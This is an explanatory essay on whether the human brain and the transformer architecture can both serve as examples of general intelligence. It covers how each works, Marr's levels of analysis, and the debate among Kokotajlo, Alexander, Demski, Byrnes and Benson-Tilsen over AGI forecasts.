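# The brain and the transformer as examples of general intelligence, and the missing line between narrow and general tools

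## Brains, transformers and stand-ins for general intelligence

General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across a very wide range of tasks, including tasks the system wasn't prepared for. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with that ability at or above the human level. Forecasters have little evidence about when AGI might arrive, because very few kinds of system do many different sorts of intellectual work. One is the human brain. The other candidate is the transformer, a neural-network design from 2017 that nearly all current large language models (LLMs) use, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

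A stand-in is a known example that people use to judge what general intelligence needs, costs or looks like. Nobody doubts that the brain qualifies, because human ability is the standard for general intelligence. People disagree about whether the transformer also qualifies, and the dispute is partly about how each system works.

### How a transformer works

A neural network consists of many simple arithmetic units. Adjustable numbers called weights set how strongly one unit affects the next. The fixed arrangement of the units is the architecture, and the weights store what the network learns. Before 2017 the leading networks for language were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and stored everything they had read so far in a single fixed-length list of numbers. As Keller and Eisenmann explain in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a recurrent network working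 through a novel has to compress or overwrite the early chapters to make room for the later ones. It also has to process the words in order, which slows training.

In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed the recurrence. Their design lets one position in a text draw directly on another, however far apart they are, and lets the computer process all positions at once during training. They built it to translate and did not write about general intelligence. Their larger model trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors and beat earlier systems at translating English into German and French. They also tried the design on one quite different task, parsing English grammar.

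Text enters a transformer as tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. A common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network has a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers learned in training. The original model used 512 numbers per token. Another set of numbers marks the token's place in the sequence, because nothing else in the design represents word order.

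The next step, attention, moves information between positions. From each token's vector the network computes three more vectors: a query, a key and a value. Multiplying the query at one position by the key at another gives a score for how well the two fit. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one, so that two scores of 2 and 0.6 become shares of about 0.8 and 0.2. The position then receives a mixture of the values in those shares. Vaswani and colleagues write the operation as

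Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V stack up the queries, keys and values of all positions and d is the length of a key. Dividing by the square root of d keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "bat". Its vector may at first carry traces of both the animal and the sport, and if "baseball" appears earlier in the text, the animal traces can drop out after attention. In a model that writes text, a mask hides the later positions, so each token can draw only on itself and what came before it.

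Several such operations, called attention heads, run side by side. A feed-forward network then works on each position separately. The attention heads and feed-forward network together make up a layer, and a transformer is a stack of layers with the same structure. Each part adds its result to the token's vector instead of overwriting it. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) compares the vector to a bank of sliders, one for each property the network can represent, which successive layers push up or down. After the last layer, a final calculation turns the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

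The weights come from training. Developers feed the network a stretch of text, compare its predicted probabilities with the token that actually follows, trace the error back through the calculation (a method called backpropagation) and shift each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Because the next token is already in the text, nobody has to label the text, and developers can use enormous amounts of it. Earlier networks usually learned one task, such as translation or judging the mood of a review, from labelled examples. Large transformers trained only to predict text turned out to handle a vast range of tasks, which surprised researchers.

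Developers next train the model on examples of instructions and good replies, then on human ratings of its answers. More recently, they have added training on problems with checkable solutions, such as those in mathematics and programming, which makes the model better at writing out intermediate steps before it answers.

After training, the weights normally stay fixed. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* describes the model's store of knowledge as frozen at that point. A user can still put new information into the text, and attention makes it available while it remains there, but the weights do not change until the developer trains the model again. The standard arrangement therefore lacks continual learning, which is lasting learning from experience during use.

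### How the brain works

The brain also consists of many units with adjustable connections, but its units are living cells. A neuron receives signals from other neurons and, when their sum is large enough, sends an electrical pulse along its fibre. The fibre ends in synapses, junctions where the pulse releases chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Much of learning consists of changes in the strength of synapses. The simplest rule for these changes, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, is that a synapse grows stronger when the neurons on both sides of it fire together. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) use this rule in their models in *Key-value memory in the brain*, but acknowledge that real learning is more complicated. Whether the brain does anything like backpropagation is an open question.

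The cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, handles much of perception, language and planning. The subcortical regions below it include the basal ganglia, which help select actions and learn from reward, and the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex and between its parts. *Content-addressable memories as a computing primitive for today's AI and beyond* (2026) raises the possibility that the loop between cortex and thalamus retrieves information somewhat as a transformer's attention does, with the cortex holding short-term traces and the thalamus routing them.

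Most neuroscientists accept that brain regions specialise to some degree, though they disagree about how sharply. Scientific American notes that people who can no longer speak after a stroke may still add numbers, compose music or play chess as well as before. The layers of a transformer all have the same design, and any specialisation among them arises during training.

A brain learns throughout life, while it works, rather than in a separate training phase after which its synapses stay fixed. It seems to divide this learning between two regions. The hippocampus, a curved structure on the inner side of the temporal lobe, matters most for remembering particular events. The neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, accumulates general knowledge over years. Gershman and colleagues compare this arrangement to a book with an index, where the hippocampus holds what is needed to find a memory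 and the neocortex holds its content. Part of their evidence is an experiment in which rats learned to expect a shock in one chamber. A day later, the rats froze only in that chamber, but after a week they also froze in a different one, as if they could no longer retrieve where the shock had happened. A brief return to the original chamber restored the distinction, except in rats with damage to the hippocampus.

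Estimates of how much a brain can store, collected by Gershman and colleagues, range from 10⁷ to 10¹⁵ bits, depending on assumptions about neurons and their connections. Any forecast that starts from the brain's "size" is subject to some of that uncertainty.

### Marr's three levels

Whether two systems are alike depends on the level of analysis. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels in 1982, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to LLMs. The computational level is the problem that a system solves. The algorithmic level is the procedure it uses, including how it represents information. The implementation level is the physical machinery. Two cash registers that add correctly are alike at the computational level, but they differ at the other two if one works in decimal with cogs and the other in binary with chips.

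When a person and an LLM recall that Michael Jordan played basketball, they solve the same problem: given a name, produce the person's sport.

Beckmann gives an idealised account of how an LLM completes "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head copies information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The feed-forward network there combines the two names into a single feature for the man, and the weights attached to that feature activate others, such as "plays basketball". A second attention head carries the result to the last position, where it raises the probability of "basketball". Recall can also take several steps. Keller and Eisenmann report that researchers who traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first arrived at Texas and then used that to reach Austin.

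Suppose a person learned about Jordan last week and now hears the name. According to Gershman and colleagues, the sound of the name acts as a query, the hippocampus finds the matching key, and the neocortical pattern that holds the content becomes active again. (The cortex may need less help with a fact learned years ago.) Mathematically, the retrieved content is a sum of stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. This sum is the attention formula when softmax sets the weights.

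That is a real similarity in procedure, but a transformer's attention searches the text in the model's context, whereas the sport Jordan plays is stored in the weights. Gershman and colleagues partly answer this objection by citing a theorem that a simple layer trained by backpropagation gives the same outputs as a key-value memory containing every training input together with the error it produced. Under Marr's scheme, however, equal outputs would not make the two the same procedure.

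Researchers have not settled what transformers do either. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on random facts and found that the vectors for the subjects stored the facts, while the feed-forward network only selected the relevant one. The same feed-forward network still selected correctly when they put in new vectors for an entirely new set of facts. Large models also differ in how they recall facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) traced factual recall mainly to early feed-forward networks in GPT models and mainly to attention in Qwen models. One architecture can therefore support more than one procedure, so a forecaster cannot infer the procedure from the architecture.

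The brain is made of cells and chemicals, while a transformer runs on chips. Even their high-level similarity holds only for a single task. Having learned to predict text affects everything an LLM does. Ku and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because "30" is more common in writing. The brain, by contrast, evolved for survival and reproduction, which require navigating and judging other people as well as predicting words.

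### Two uses of a stand-in

These differences matter more for some inferences than for others. The simplest use of a stand-in is to prove that something is possible. The brain proves that a physical system small enough to fit in a skull can have general intelligence, even if nobody understands how it works. The transformer proves only that a network with a uniform structure can do the tasks such systems already perform. These include writing, translation and programming, and LLMs reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

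A stand-in can also serve as evidence of how hard general intelligence is to build, or how near it is, but it must meet a much higher standard for this use. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo rejects the common inference that a machine to rival the brain must be far off because the brain is so intricate and poorly understood. He argues that evolution tends to produce intricate designs even when simple ones would work, so the brain would look the same even if a simple network ten times its size were enough to rival it. He counts a feature of the brain as evidence of difficulty only if AI needs that feature and developers are unlikely to find it soon.

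Optimists face the same demand. A forecaster who expects AGI once networks match the brain in size and train for the equivalent of a human lifetime assumes that size and training time are the quantities that matter. Kokotajlo leans toward this view, but he calls his main evidence for it, the history of flight, weak.

For this second use, the two examples fail for different reasons. The brain is certainly general, but no engineer has built one, and the immense number of generations evolution took to produce it may be a poor guide to how long a deliberate search would take. Companies build transformers to order and know what each one costs, but they cannot show to everyone's satisfaction that these transformers are general.

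Some people think the brain and the transformer are the same kind of thing, large networks that get their abilities from training, so both may serve as stand-ins for general intelligence. Others think the transformer is a different kind of tool, and that its success is little evidence about the brain's other abilities. The neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher, speaking to Scientific American, compared the transformer to a very good corkscrew and the brain to a Swiss Army knife. A third view is that nobody can yet sort AI designs into narrow and general tools, so it is undecided whether the transformer can serve as a stand-in.

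## The case that brain and transformer are the same kind of thing

People who put the brain and the transformer in one category mostly accept the differences described above, but they deny that these reveal much about how hard a general machine is to build. They think engineers can skip most of the biology or work it out along the way.

### Why a complicated brain is weak evidence

Kokotajlo published his version of the argument in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT. He writes about "transformative AI", a wider category than AGI. A sufficiently powerful research tool would count, even if people still beat it at other things. His reasoning comes to this:

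1. Evolution usually produces designs that are complex, hard to understand and efficient, even when a simple and wasteful design would serve human purposes about as well.
2. Suppose transformative AI needed only a simple network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long. Evolution would still have given people the brains they have.
3. An observation that is about equally likely whether a claim is true or false is almost no evidence about that claim.
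4. So the brain's complexity, mysteriousness and efficiency are almost no evidence that transformative AI is hard to build.

Kokotajlo leaves the third step unstated, but it is a standard rule of probability. A piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by a factor called the likelihood ratio, which here is

P(complex brain | AI is hard) / P(complex brain | AI is easy)

If evolution would have produced a complex brain in either case, the ratio is close to 1 and the odds stay where they were.

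He gives five reasons for the second step. First, organisms often baffle people even where a simple machine can do the same job. Before the Wright brothers, for example, observers could not explain how buzzards flew without beating their wings. Second, a brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, hamper movement and make birth harder, so evolution favours clever shortcuts in a small brain. Third, ten times as much learning would need a far longer childhood, with more chances to be eaten, which favours instinct over experience. Fourth, evolution can add refinements easily, because millions of individuals live and die in any case. Finally, an animal with a very able brain but no instincts might take no interest in reproducing, so perhaps most of the brain's inherited structure steers behaviour and adds nothing to ability.

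The points about energy and childhood are hard to dispute, but the one about goals is a guess, as Kokotajlo acknowledges. His conclusion removes a reason for thinking AI is hard but doesn't suggest that it is easy, so someone who expects AGI to need an undiscovered idea can accept all four steps.

Such a person has to say what is missing, and Kokotajlo works through the candidate he takes most seriously, sample efficiency (how much a system learns from a given amount of experience). People learn from far less data than AI does, but that alone isn't enough, because planes work fine despite using energy far less efficiently than birds. A better argument is that the jobs that would make AI transformative, such as running a company or designing chips, offer little data, and a slow learner would make expensive mistakes or learn skills too late for them to be useful. Anyone making this argument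 also has to show that the problem will last. Researchers have worked on it for decades, and although networks become more sample-efficient as they grow, on the current trend they might still be less sample-efficient than people even at several hundred times their present size.

Kokotajlo calls this a good argument but doesn't accept it. He hasn't checked its claims, and some seem false to him. He also suspects that a critic in 1895 could have made an equally plausible case that flying machines needed a bird's energy efficiency, or that people wouldn't learn to control them soon.

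### The graph of engines and bird muscle

Kokotajlo takes his positive evidence from flight. He imagines a sceptic in the late 1800s who points out that birds flap while machines have propellers, that air seeping between the feathers might matter, and that nobody knows how birds steer. An optimist replies that the important quantity is an engine's power-to-weight ratio, and that a working aircraft should follow within a few years once engines match bird muscle.

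The graph tests the optimist's forecast by plotting the power-to-weight ratio of engines by date, with a bar marking the ratio for bird muscle. The engines improve over time and reach the bar at about the time powered flight began. Kokotajlo had guessed this before he saw any figures. Halfway through his first draft, he looked up the Wright brothers' engine and found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle. He then hired an assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect the rest of the data. He concludes that the decade of the first powered flight depended on engine progress, though insight and experiment determined who achieved it.

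The data are rough, partly because Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines. Many of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, which understates the engine's power-to-weight ratio, and the figure for birds comes from the muscles of one species. Kokotajlo argues that these problems don't change the overall result much, and that the graph would look basically the same even if the figure for birds were doubled or halved.

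A larger difficulty is that flight is a single case. Readers of the essay pointed out that flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, whereas human-level intelligence evolved once, so flight may be the easier problem. One proposed nuclear fusion as a counterexample. An optimist could have named temperature and pressure as the important quantities and assumed that stronger magnets would control the hot gas, yet commercial fusion power has still not arrived. Kokotajlo himself wants a wider survey of inventions with an obvious counterpart in nature, to find out whether flight was typical.

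For AI, the counterpart of bird muscle is the milestone mentioned earlier, a network the size of the brain trained for a human lifetime. He estimated that the largest network of early 2021 was about a thousandth of that size.

He also explains why passing the milestone should help even if the first attempts fail. Computing power can replace ideas in two ways: researchers can use it to search automatically for better designs, or to make the problem easier so that a cruder design works. He calls the second use extra brute force and considers it arguably more important. With engines a hundred times more powerful for their weight, somebody would have built a flying machine without the Wrights' insights, because even a very inefficient craft could have got off the ground. Similarly, if a brain-sized network proves too hard to get right, developers can make it ten times larger, train it ten times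 longer and try again.

The claim is that a designer with power to spare has more designs to choose from, and so finds a working one sooner. Extra power doesn't make every design work. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed with a hundred times the power. Kokotajlo illustrated the claim with a U-shaped craft that had rotors at the tips and a low centre of gravity to steady it. After a reader corrected him, he admitted that a low centre of gravity wouldn't steady the craft, but he stood by the general point. His mistake is a small example of how a detail that looks trivial on paper can turn out to be an engineering problem.

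### What evolution was economising on

One exchange in the comments bears on whether the brain can serve as a yardstick. A commenter accepted that the brain's complexity proves little, but expected artificial networks to need more data than people do, because a network has to learn things that evolution can build into a brain. The commenter used scaling laws to estimate how much training a brain-sized network would need. These formulas, fitted to earlier language models, relate a network's errors to its size and the amount of data it learns from. They can also be used to work out how to divide a fixed amount of computation between size and data.

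Kokotajlo doubted that the formulas applied to a brain. The commenter replied that the comparison was fair because evolution presumably also selected for the best performance for a given amount of computation.

Kokotajlo answered that evolution faced a different tradeoff. A developer can trade size against training time because both use computation. For an animal, a bigger brain requires more food and a longer childhood brings more danger, and there is no fixed rate of exchange between the two. For all anyone knew, he wrote, a brain a thousand times smaller with ten times the training would be superior. The commenter still objected that birds weren't selected for power-to-weight ratio alone either, yet the graph ignores the other selection pressures. Kokotajlo said the graph had never depended on the assumption that birds were selected for that ratio alone.

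Kokotajlo seems right that a formula for using computation well need not describe an animal. But his answer also weakens the case for his own milestone. If predators and the width of the birth canal helped determine the brain's size and the length of childhood, there is no particular reason to expect success from a network that matches those two numbers. It might need much less of either, or much more. He deliberately defined both quantities loosely and allowed that the milestone could be further away than it seems.

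### Wings and family trees

A simpler argument for one category is an analogy with wings. Unlike a plane's wing, a bird's wing has feathers, folds in the middle and flaps, but people call both wings because they share a shape, the airfoil. Air moves faster and at lower pressure over an airfoil than under it, and the pressure difference holds the bird or plane up. Somebody who had only seen airships would be badly misled if told that a plane was a faster airship. Supporters of this argument think that calling an LLM "just an algorithm" misleads in the same way, because the listener pictures long division or a chess program made of hand-written rules.

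On this view, much of what neuroscientists list as missing from artificial networks may be as unnecessary for intelligence as feathers are for flight. Researchers have tried adding some of it, including more realistic model neurons, networks that communicate in pulses, and learning rules a brain could plausibly use. Supporters of this view say the results were usually slower or worse than simple units and backpropagation, so developers kept using those.

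That is some evidence that those features are not needed for the tasks researchers tried. It can't show that they are unnecessary for general intelligence, since a feature might matter only for an ability researchers didn't test. The comparison with flight is also incomplete, because engineers can say what an airfoil does and measure the lift, while supporters of the comparison can only guess that neural networks, biological or artificial, have something special about them. Supporters reply that early aviators also recognised the importance of wings before anyone had a full theory of lift.

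In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander makes a related argument that doesn't require the transformer to be the right design. He draws the history of AI as a family tree. Neural networks date from the 1950s, networks with several layers from 1967, modern deep learning (training networks with many layers) from about 2010 and the transformer from 2017. Later branches added step-by-step reasoning and training on human ratings. Alexander asks where on this tree AGI would branch off. He thinks it will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is a neural network and is generally intelligent. He thinks it will probably also use deep learning, which he considers a reasonable, though inexact, way to reproduce the brain's learning on a computer.

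According to Alexander, two well-known critics of LLMs still see a possible role for deep learning in AGI: Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning but not from LLMs, and Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. So even if transformers don't lead to AGI, their successor may be closely related to them. Alexander estimates how long such a successor would take to appear and argues that it could be soon.

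The step from the brain to neural networks is weaker than he suggests. The brain shows that one kind of network can be general, which doesn't rule out other routes. By the same reasoning, a forecaster in 1890 could have said that flying machines would very likely flap, because birds do. Planes ended up sharing the fixed wing with birds, but not the flapping. The brain also doesn't belong on the tree by descent. The designers of early artificial networks borrowed from what they knew of the brain, but what they borrowed may or may not include the part that makes it general. Deep learning also relies on backpropagation, which the brain may not use.

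### Rising ceilings

These arguments start from the brain, but the AI researcher Abram Demski starts from the progress of LLMs in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. At first he suggested that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at the human level. By his rough comparison, GPT-1 wrote like a child in elementary school in 2018, GPT-4 like an undergraduate in 2023, and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student in 2024. Benson-Tilsen answered that models learn from text that people wrote, so one would expect them to stall at the human level. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had put it.

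Demski instead considers the limits of each training method. A model that only predicts text can at best do what people have written down in large amounts. Training on human ratings raises that limit to what people can recognise as good, which is more than they can produce. Training on problems with checkable answers raises it again, to whatever a computer can test, and a test can be harder than any human could pass. Developers have the model write out many lines of reasoning and train it on those that lead to correct answers. Demski counts the changes of method in 2022 and 2024 as evidence that companies find a new approach when the old one reaches its limit.

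Demski thinks a model that combined everything people already know, and drew all the conclusions that follow, would outdo human experts at most questions without much originality. He thinks it might also go beyond deduction, and cites an experiment in which LLMs saw only the inputs and outputs of an unidentified computer function and could sometimes write its code. Benson-Tilsen thinks the experiment shows a model attaching a label to a concept it already had.

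Somebody at an earlier live debate compared all this to whack-a-mole. Each time a critic names a weakness, an optimist suggests a fix, but there will be further weaknesses that nobody has thought of. Demski accepts the comparison but denies that it helps the critic, because a company that fails to give a model some ability can try again as often as it can afford. It doesn't need a theory of intelligence that predicts every obstacle. This is a good reply to the claim that a long list of faults makes success impossible. It doesn't show when success will come, however, because retries help only if the methods people are trying can produce the next fix.

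At least one of the weaknesses he listed had already disappeared when he wrote. Earlier LLMs lagged on HellaSwag, a test of physical intuition, but the newest models of 2025 had nearly mastered it. He also found that when models were asked to prove a new theorem, their proofs usually contained a hidden basic error, often assuming what they were supposed to prove. That weakness has at least shrunk, since the gold-medal result at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad required correct proofs for unfamiliar problems. But Olympiad problems have known solutions that a strong student can find in a few hours, and there is no guarantee that a new theorem can be proved that easily.

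Other items on the list are harder to score. Demski mentioned that when Claude played Pokémon, it went round in circles because it had to keep summarising its history to save space. Google's Gemini had already finished a Pokémon game by then, but its developers adjusted the harness, the software around the model, while it played. Demski expected calculators and other tools to make up for poor arithmetic, which solves the user's problem without changing the network. His remaining worry was the amount of data that models need, which high scores don't measure because a model can earn them after reading more than any person could in many lifetimes. On that point he relied on larger models' better sample efficiency and on BabyLM, a competition in which small transformers learned language from about as much text as a child encounters.

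Demski thinks transformers can match the fast, automatic pattern recognition that psychologists call System 1, and that developers can build slower reasoning on top of it. He doesn't think size alone would make a transformer equal to a brain, because even one many times larger would lose track of nested brackets at some depth where a person could continue with effort. He also thinks the choice of learning method has mattered less in the past than how well people implemented it, so he sees the transformer as one workable design among several.

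By the end of the debate he had lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would begin to explosively improve its own abilities before 2030 from about 50% to about 30%. Training methods had changed only every two years or so, and he now saw two ways this could happen by then. One or two more such changes could produce AI research assistants capable of major innovation, or larger training runs alone could do so before the money for them ran out around 2028.

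### What has to be true

The transformer can stand in for general intelligence only if what it shares with the brain is what makes the brain general. The most obvious shared feature is a large number of simple units whose connections change with experience, but the network LeCun built in the 1980s to read postcodes had this too, and it did nothing else. Supporters of the comparison therefore need a further condition, usually scale: more units, more training and a much wider range of material to learn from. On that account, the postcode reader and the brain differ in degree, with an LLM somewhere between them.

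Demski makes the same point by imagining every AI system placed on a spectrum from narrow to general. He says there would be an enormous gap between LLMs and all the rest, from chess engines to programs that match taxis with passengers. This gap in capability gives the view some support, since it opened as networks grew and their training broadened, but it doesn't establish that the brain became general for the same reason.

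The main rival explanation for the brain's generality is its inherited structure. Kokotajlo guesses that most of this structure steers behaviour. If he is right, a network without it would lose some instincts but no ability. But if children need some of it to learn a new concept from a few examples, a transformer could share the brain's broad plan and still lack what makes the brain general.

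## The case that the transformer is a different kind of tool

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now studies the brain for the sake of AI safety, thinks the brain and the transformer differ in kind, even though he believes the brain holds little inherited knowledge. He estimates that more than 90% of the brain by volume exists only to run algorithms that learn from scratch, a reading of the neuroscience that *The case for Claude and ChatGPT having subjective experiences* describes as somewhat iconoclastic. He thinks the most important thing people inherit is a way of learning, and that transformers don't have it.

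Others on this side of the dispute think transformers lack something else. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Demski's opponent in the debate, thinks they lack a great many ideas rather than one. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks they lack goals and experience. Evidence against one of these positions may not count against the others.

### One undiscovered way of learning

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that LLMs lack. He sets the bar for AGI at a system that could write a business plan, found a company and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue, with no human help. He wrote that AI in 2025 was nowhere near that. It could do pieces of the work, but people had to assign the tasks and keep the project on course. He expects LLMs will never manage it, whatever further training or software developers add, though he says he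 won't defend that belief in the essay.

Byrnes argues that a better learning method exists. People can start companies, so some algorithm can do it. That algorithm has to be simple enough for a fairly small genome to specify, along with the rest of the body, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet the same brain design, without modification, produced farming, science and rockets, none of which has an obvious connection to life on the African savannah. Byrnes attributes this ability to the cortex, which consists of about a hundred million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. There are dozens of theories about what the layers do. If one were correct and complete, he argues, somebody could turn it into a program that did everything the cortex does, but so far the theories have produced only toy simulations. He concludes that at least one very powerful learning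 method remains undiscovered.

The last step is open to doubt. A reader of the essay objected that researchers might not recognise a familiar algorithm in the cortex, because neurons can't carry out backpropagation in the usual way and would have to approximate it by some strange means. Nobody has a working theory of how the cortex learns, but that doesn't show that its method is unknown to engineers or better than theirs.

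The same reader pointed out that several newer architectures, including RWKV and Mamba, roughly match the transformer without clearly beating it, and inferred that most of the gains come from scale. Another reader replied that the whole approach might be what limits them all. Comparing these networks can't settle the question, because they differ mainly in architecture, while Byrnes's complaint is about how they learn. Developers train them all in much the same way on much the same text.

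The argument from the genome is also incomplete. A small genome limits how complicated the brain's method can be, but that limit is far above a single idea. One critic suggested that the brain might depend on something like 20 separate innovations, each hard to discover, and noted that the genome has plenty of room for them.

Byrnes also has to explain why nobody has found the core when it would be worth so much money. He concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in very profitable technologies, but gives examples of simple ideas that arrived late, such as wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. He adds that a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, has long carried a million-dollar prize and could turn out to be elegant despite being very hard to find. His examples show that a simple idea can escape notice, but they are little evidence of how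 likely that is in a field with so many people searching.

### Learning to run a restaurant

Byrnes's contrast between how people and LLMs acquire skills is easier to test than his claims about the cortex. If a company wanted AI to do a new kind of industrial design, an economist would expect engineers to spend a long time adapting the system. Many people who expect LLMs to become AGI think other AIs will eventually do the adapting. Byrnes thinks a real AGI wouldn't need anyone to adapt it. Eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and a person who wants to learn industrial design can work it out. Someone given an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot will steer it much better after a few hours, without a research project first.

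In the discussion that followed, Byrnes said that if supporters of LLMs were asked how one would learn to run a restaurant, they would probably propose collecting a huge set of emails and files from successful restaurant owners and training the model on them, or building a simulated restaurant where it could practise. No human owner has learned the trade that way. Such a project may be slow or expensive, and it may be impossible if nobody kept the right records.

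A commenter answered that the difference hardly matters, because in both cases some process ends with a system that can do the job. The commenter argued that people also go to school and plan how to learn a skill, and that they might benefit from building their own practice material for hard tasks, especially if they could learn something once and copy the result into many workers, as AI can. Byrnes accepted that how AI acquires a skill would matter little to his argument about the pace of progress if the process were always about as quick, cheap and feasible as human learning. They therefore disagree about work for which good training material is scarce.

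LLMs and people also learn differently from human language. When an LLM in training repeatedly sees a certain reply in a certain context, it becomes more likely to give that reply there. A person who hears a friend say something odd may ask what the friend means, and can learn to predict what the friend would say without starting to say it too. Byrnes thinks a reflex to copy would get in the way of understanding. He also points to children who grow up without a grammatical language and invent one together, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with a new sign language. He argues that an LLM trained without any grammatical language would not begin producing it.

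There is some evidence against that last claim. A commenter cited a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel in which networks in a shared simulated environment, with no language to copy, developed symbols whose meanings people could interpret, though the system was far simpler than a human language. Communicating helped the networks do their task, which isn't true of an LLM predicting text, so the experiment suggests that the task matters as much as the kind of network.

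Byrnes believes that LLMs owe nearly all their power to imitation and will therefore struggle to go far beyond what people already know. That belief fits the models of 2023 better than later ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, driven by reasoning models, which developers train partly on problems with checkable answers. The method doesn't appear to have reached its limit. But training on a large collection of checkable problems is also the kind of purpose-built training that Byrnes had in mind, so the acceleration isn't evidence that LLMs learn a trade as people do.

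Gains in efficiency are ambiguous for a similar reason. Byrnes's follow-up, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (2026), starts from three estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. These gains may not all come from improvements in how LLMs learn. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts better data and training techniques together with better algorithms, and a model that learns faster from better-chosen text may be using the same learning method.

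An LLM that built the billion-dollar company would refute Byrnes, but that is a hard test to pass. As one reader remarked, most people also have a manager who assigns their tasks. His case would already be weaker if an LLM started a job for which nobody had gathered records or built a simulator, and improved over a few weeks of ordinary work about as much as a new employee does.

### The cortex or what lies below it

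One reader, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, accepted that LLMs lack something important but thought Byrnes was looking in the wrong part of the brain. In this reader's view, the cortex and the transformer do roughly the same thing, building an enormous predictive model of the world, though the cortex might do it more efficiently. The reader thought the biggest differences between people and LLMs come from the regions below the cortex, which have no equivalent in an LLM. AGI would then probably come from adding parts to an LLM rather than from a new approach.

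Elsewhere in the discussion, Byrnes said he considers the cortex the "secret sauce". He thinks the brain's other parts are either irrelevant to LLMs or already familiar to the people who build them. For example, researchers know about feedback loops and learning from predictions of reward, and use them where they help.

This reply assumes that knowing a technique in general is enough. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* gives a reason to doubt it. The essay divides modern AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and argues that researchers have largely mastered the first two but barely explored the third. A training signal defines what counts as doing well for a network. An LLM has only a few, mainly the next token, human ratings and checked answers. The essay's author proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many highly specific signals, which may train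 different parts of the cortex to learn what an animal needs. If so, engineers could understand how learning from reward works and still not know which rewards to use.

Abilities are also hard to credit to a single brain region. In one of the simplest kinds of learning, an animal learns to blink at a signal because a puff of air follows. In another exchange under Byrnes's essay, a reader claimed that only the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, can learn such responses. Someone else replied that this is true when the signal lasts until the puff arrives, but that if there is a gap between them, the animal also needs its hippocampus and part of its frontal cortex. A learned fear response depends on another region, the amygdala. If a learned blink can require three regions, running a restaurant presumably requires more than the cortex. Byrnes allows that the cortex works with the thalamus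 and basal ganglia.

Developers could help decide between the two sides by leaving the transformer as it is and adding a richer set of rewards, or a memory that changes with use. If the result learned new work as quickly and lastingly as a person, the transformer would have been a fair stand-in for the cortex, though not for the whole brain. If many such additions made little difference, Byrnes's view would look more plausible.

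Byrnes expects the new approach to use a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns which ones lead to reward. According to Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Byrnes means the actor-critic type. One part, the actor, chooses what to do, and another, the critic, estimates how well things are going, so the actor can learn from changes in that estimate without waiting for the final outcome. Engineers have used this arrangement for decades, so it can't be the undiscovered core on its own.

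### Many ideas instead of one

Benson-Tilsen begins with an argument he thinks people who expect AGI soon make implicitly. The argument is that AI can do more and more tasks, so although it may still be bad at truly new ones, current research will soon fix that. He asks what justifies this inference. Progress on familiar tasks is evidence about unfamiliar ones only if both draw on the same ability, and the two sides disagree about whether they do. A forecaster could avoid the problem by arguing that AI needn't be creative itself if it can help human researchers find what is missing, and Demski's case relies partly on this argument.

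Benson-Tilsen thinks a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, meaning ideas about how to learn and think. Evolution found them by varying many features of the brain over a very long time. It got detailed feedback because each design had to grow into a working mind through a lifetime of seeing, acting and thinking. He says human researchers have few such ideas, and that the ones they have aren't impressive.

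Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes agree that LLMs are missing something, but they disagree about how much. If Byrnes is right, one discovery could be enough, whereas Benson-Tilsen's view implies that a laboratory would still need to make many more.

If Kokotajlo's argument about evolution is right, the presence of clever ideas in the brain doesn't show that a machine needs them. Benson-Tilsen therefore has to show that something is missing from what current systems do.

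He argues this mainly by distinguishing between originating an idea and copying it. A person originates an idea if it arises in their own thinking, even if others already know it. He thinks children learn mostly in this way. A child works out what chairs are from living among them and later attaches the word "chair" to that concept. He says an LLM gets its concepts from people who had them first. He thinks that when we ask whether AGI is near, we are asking about the ability to originate ideas.

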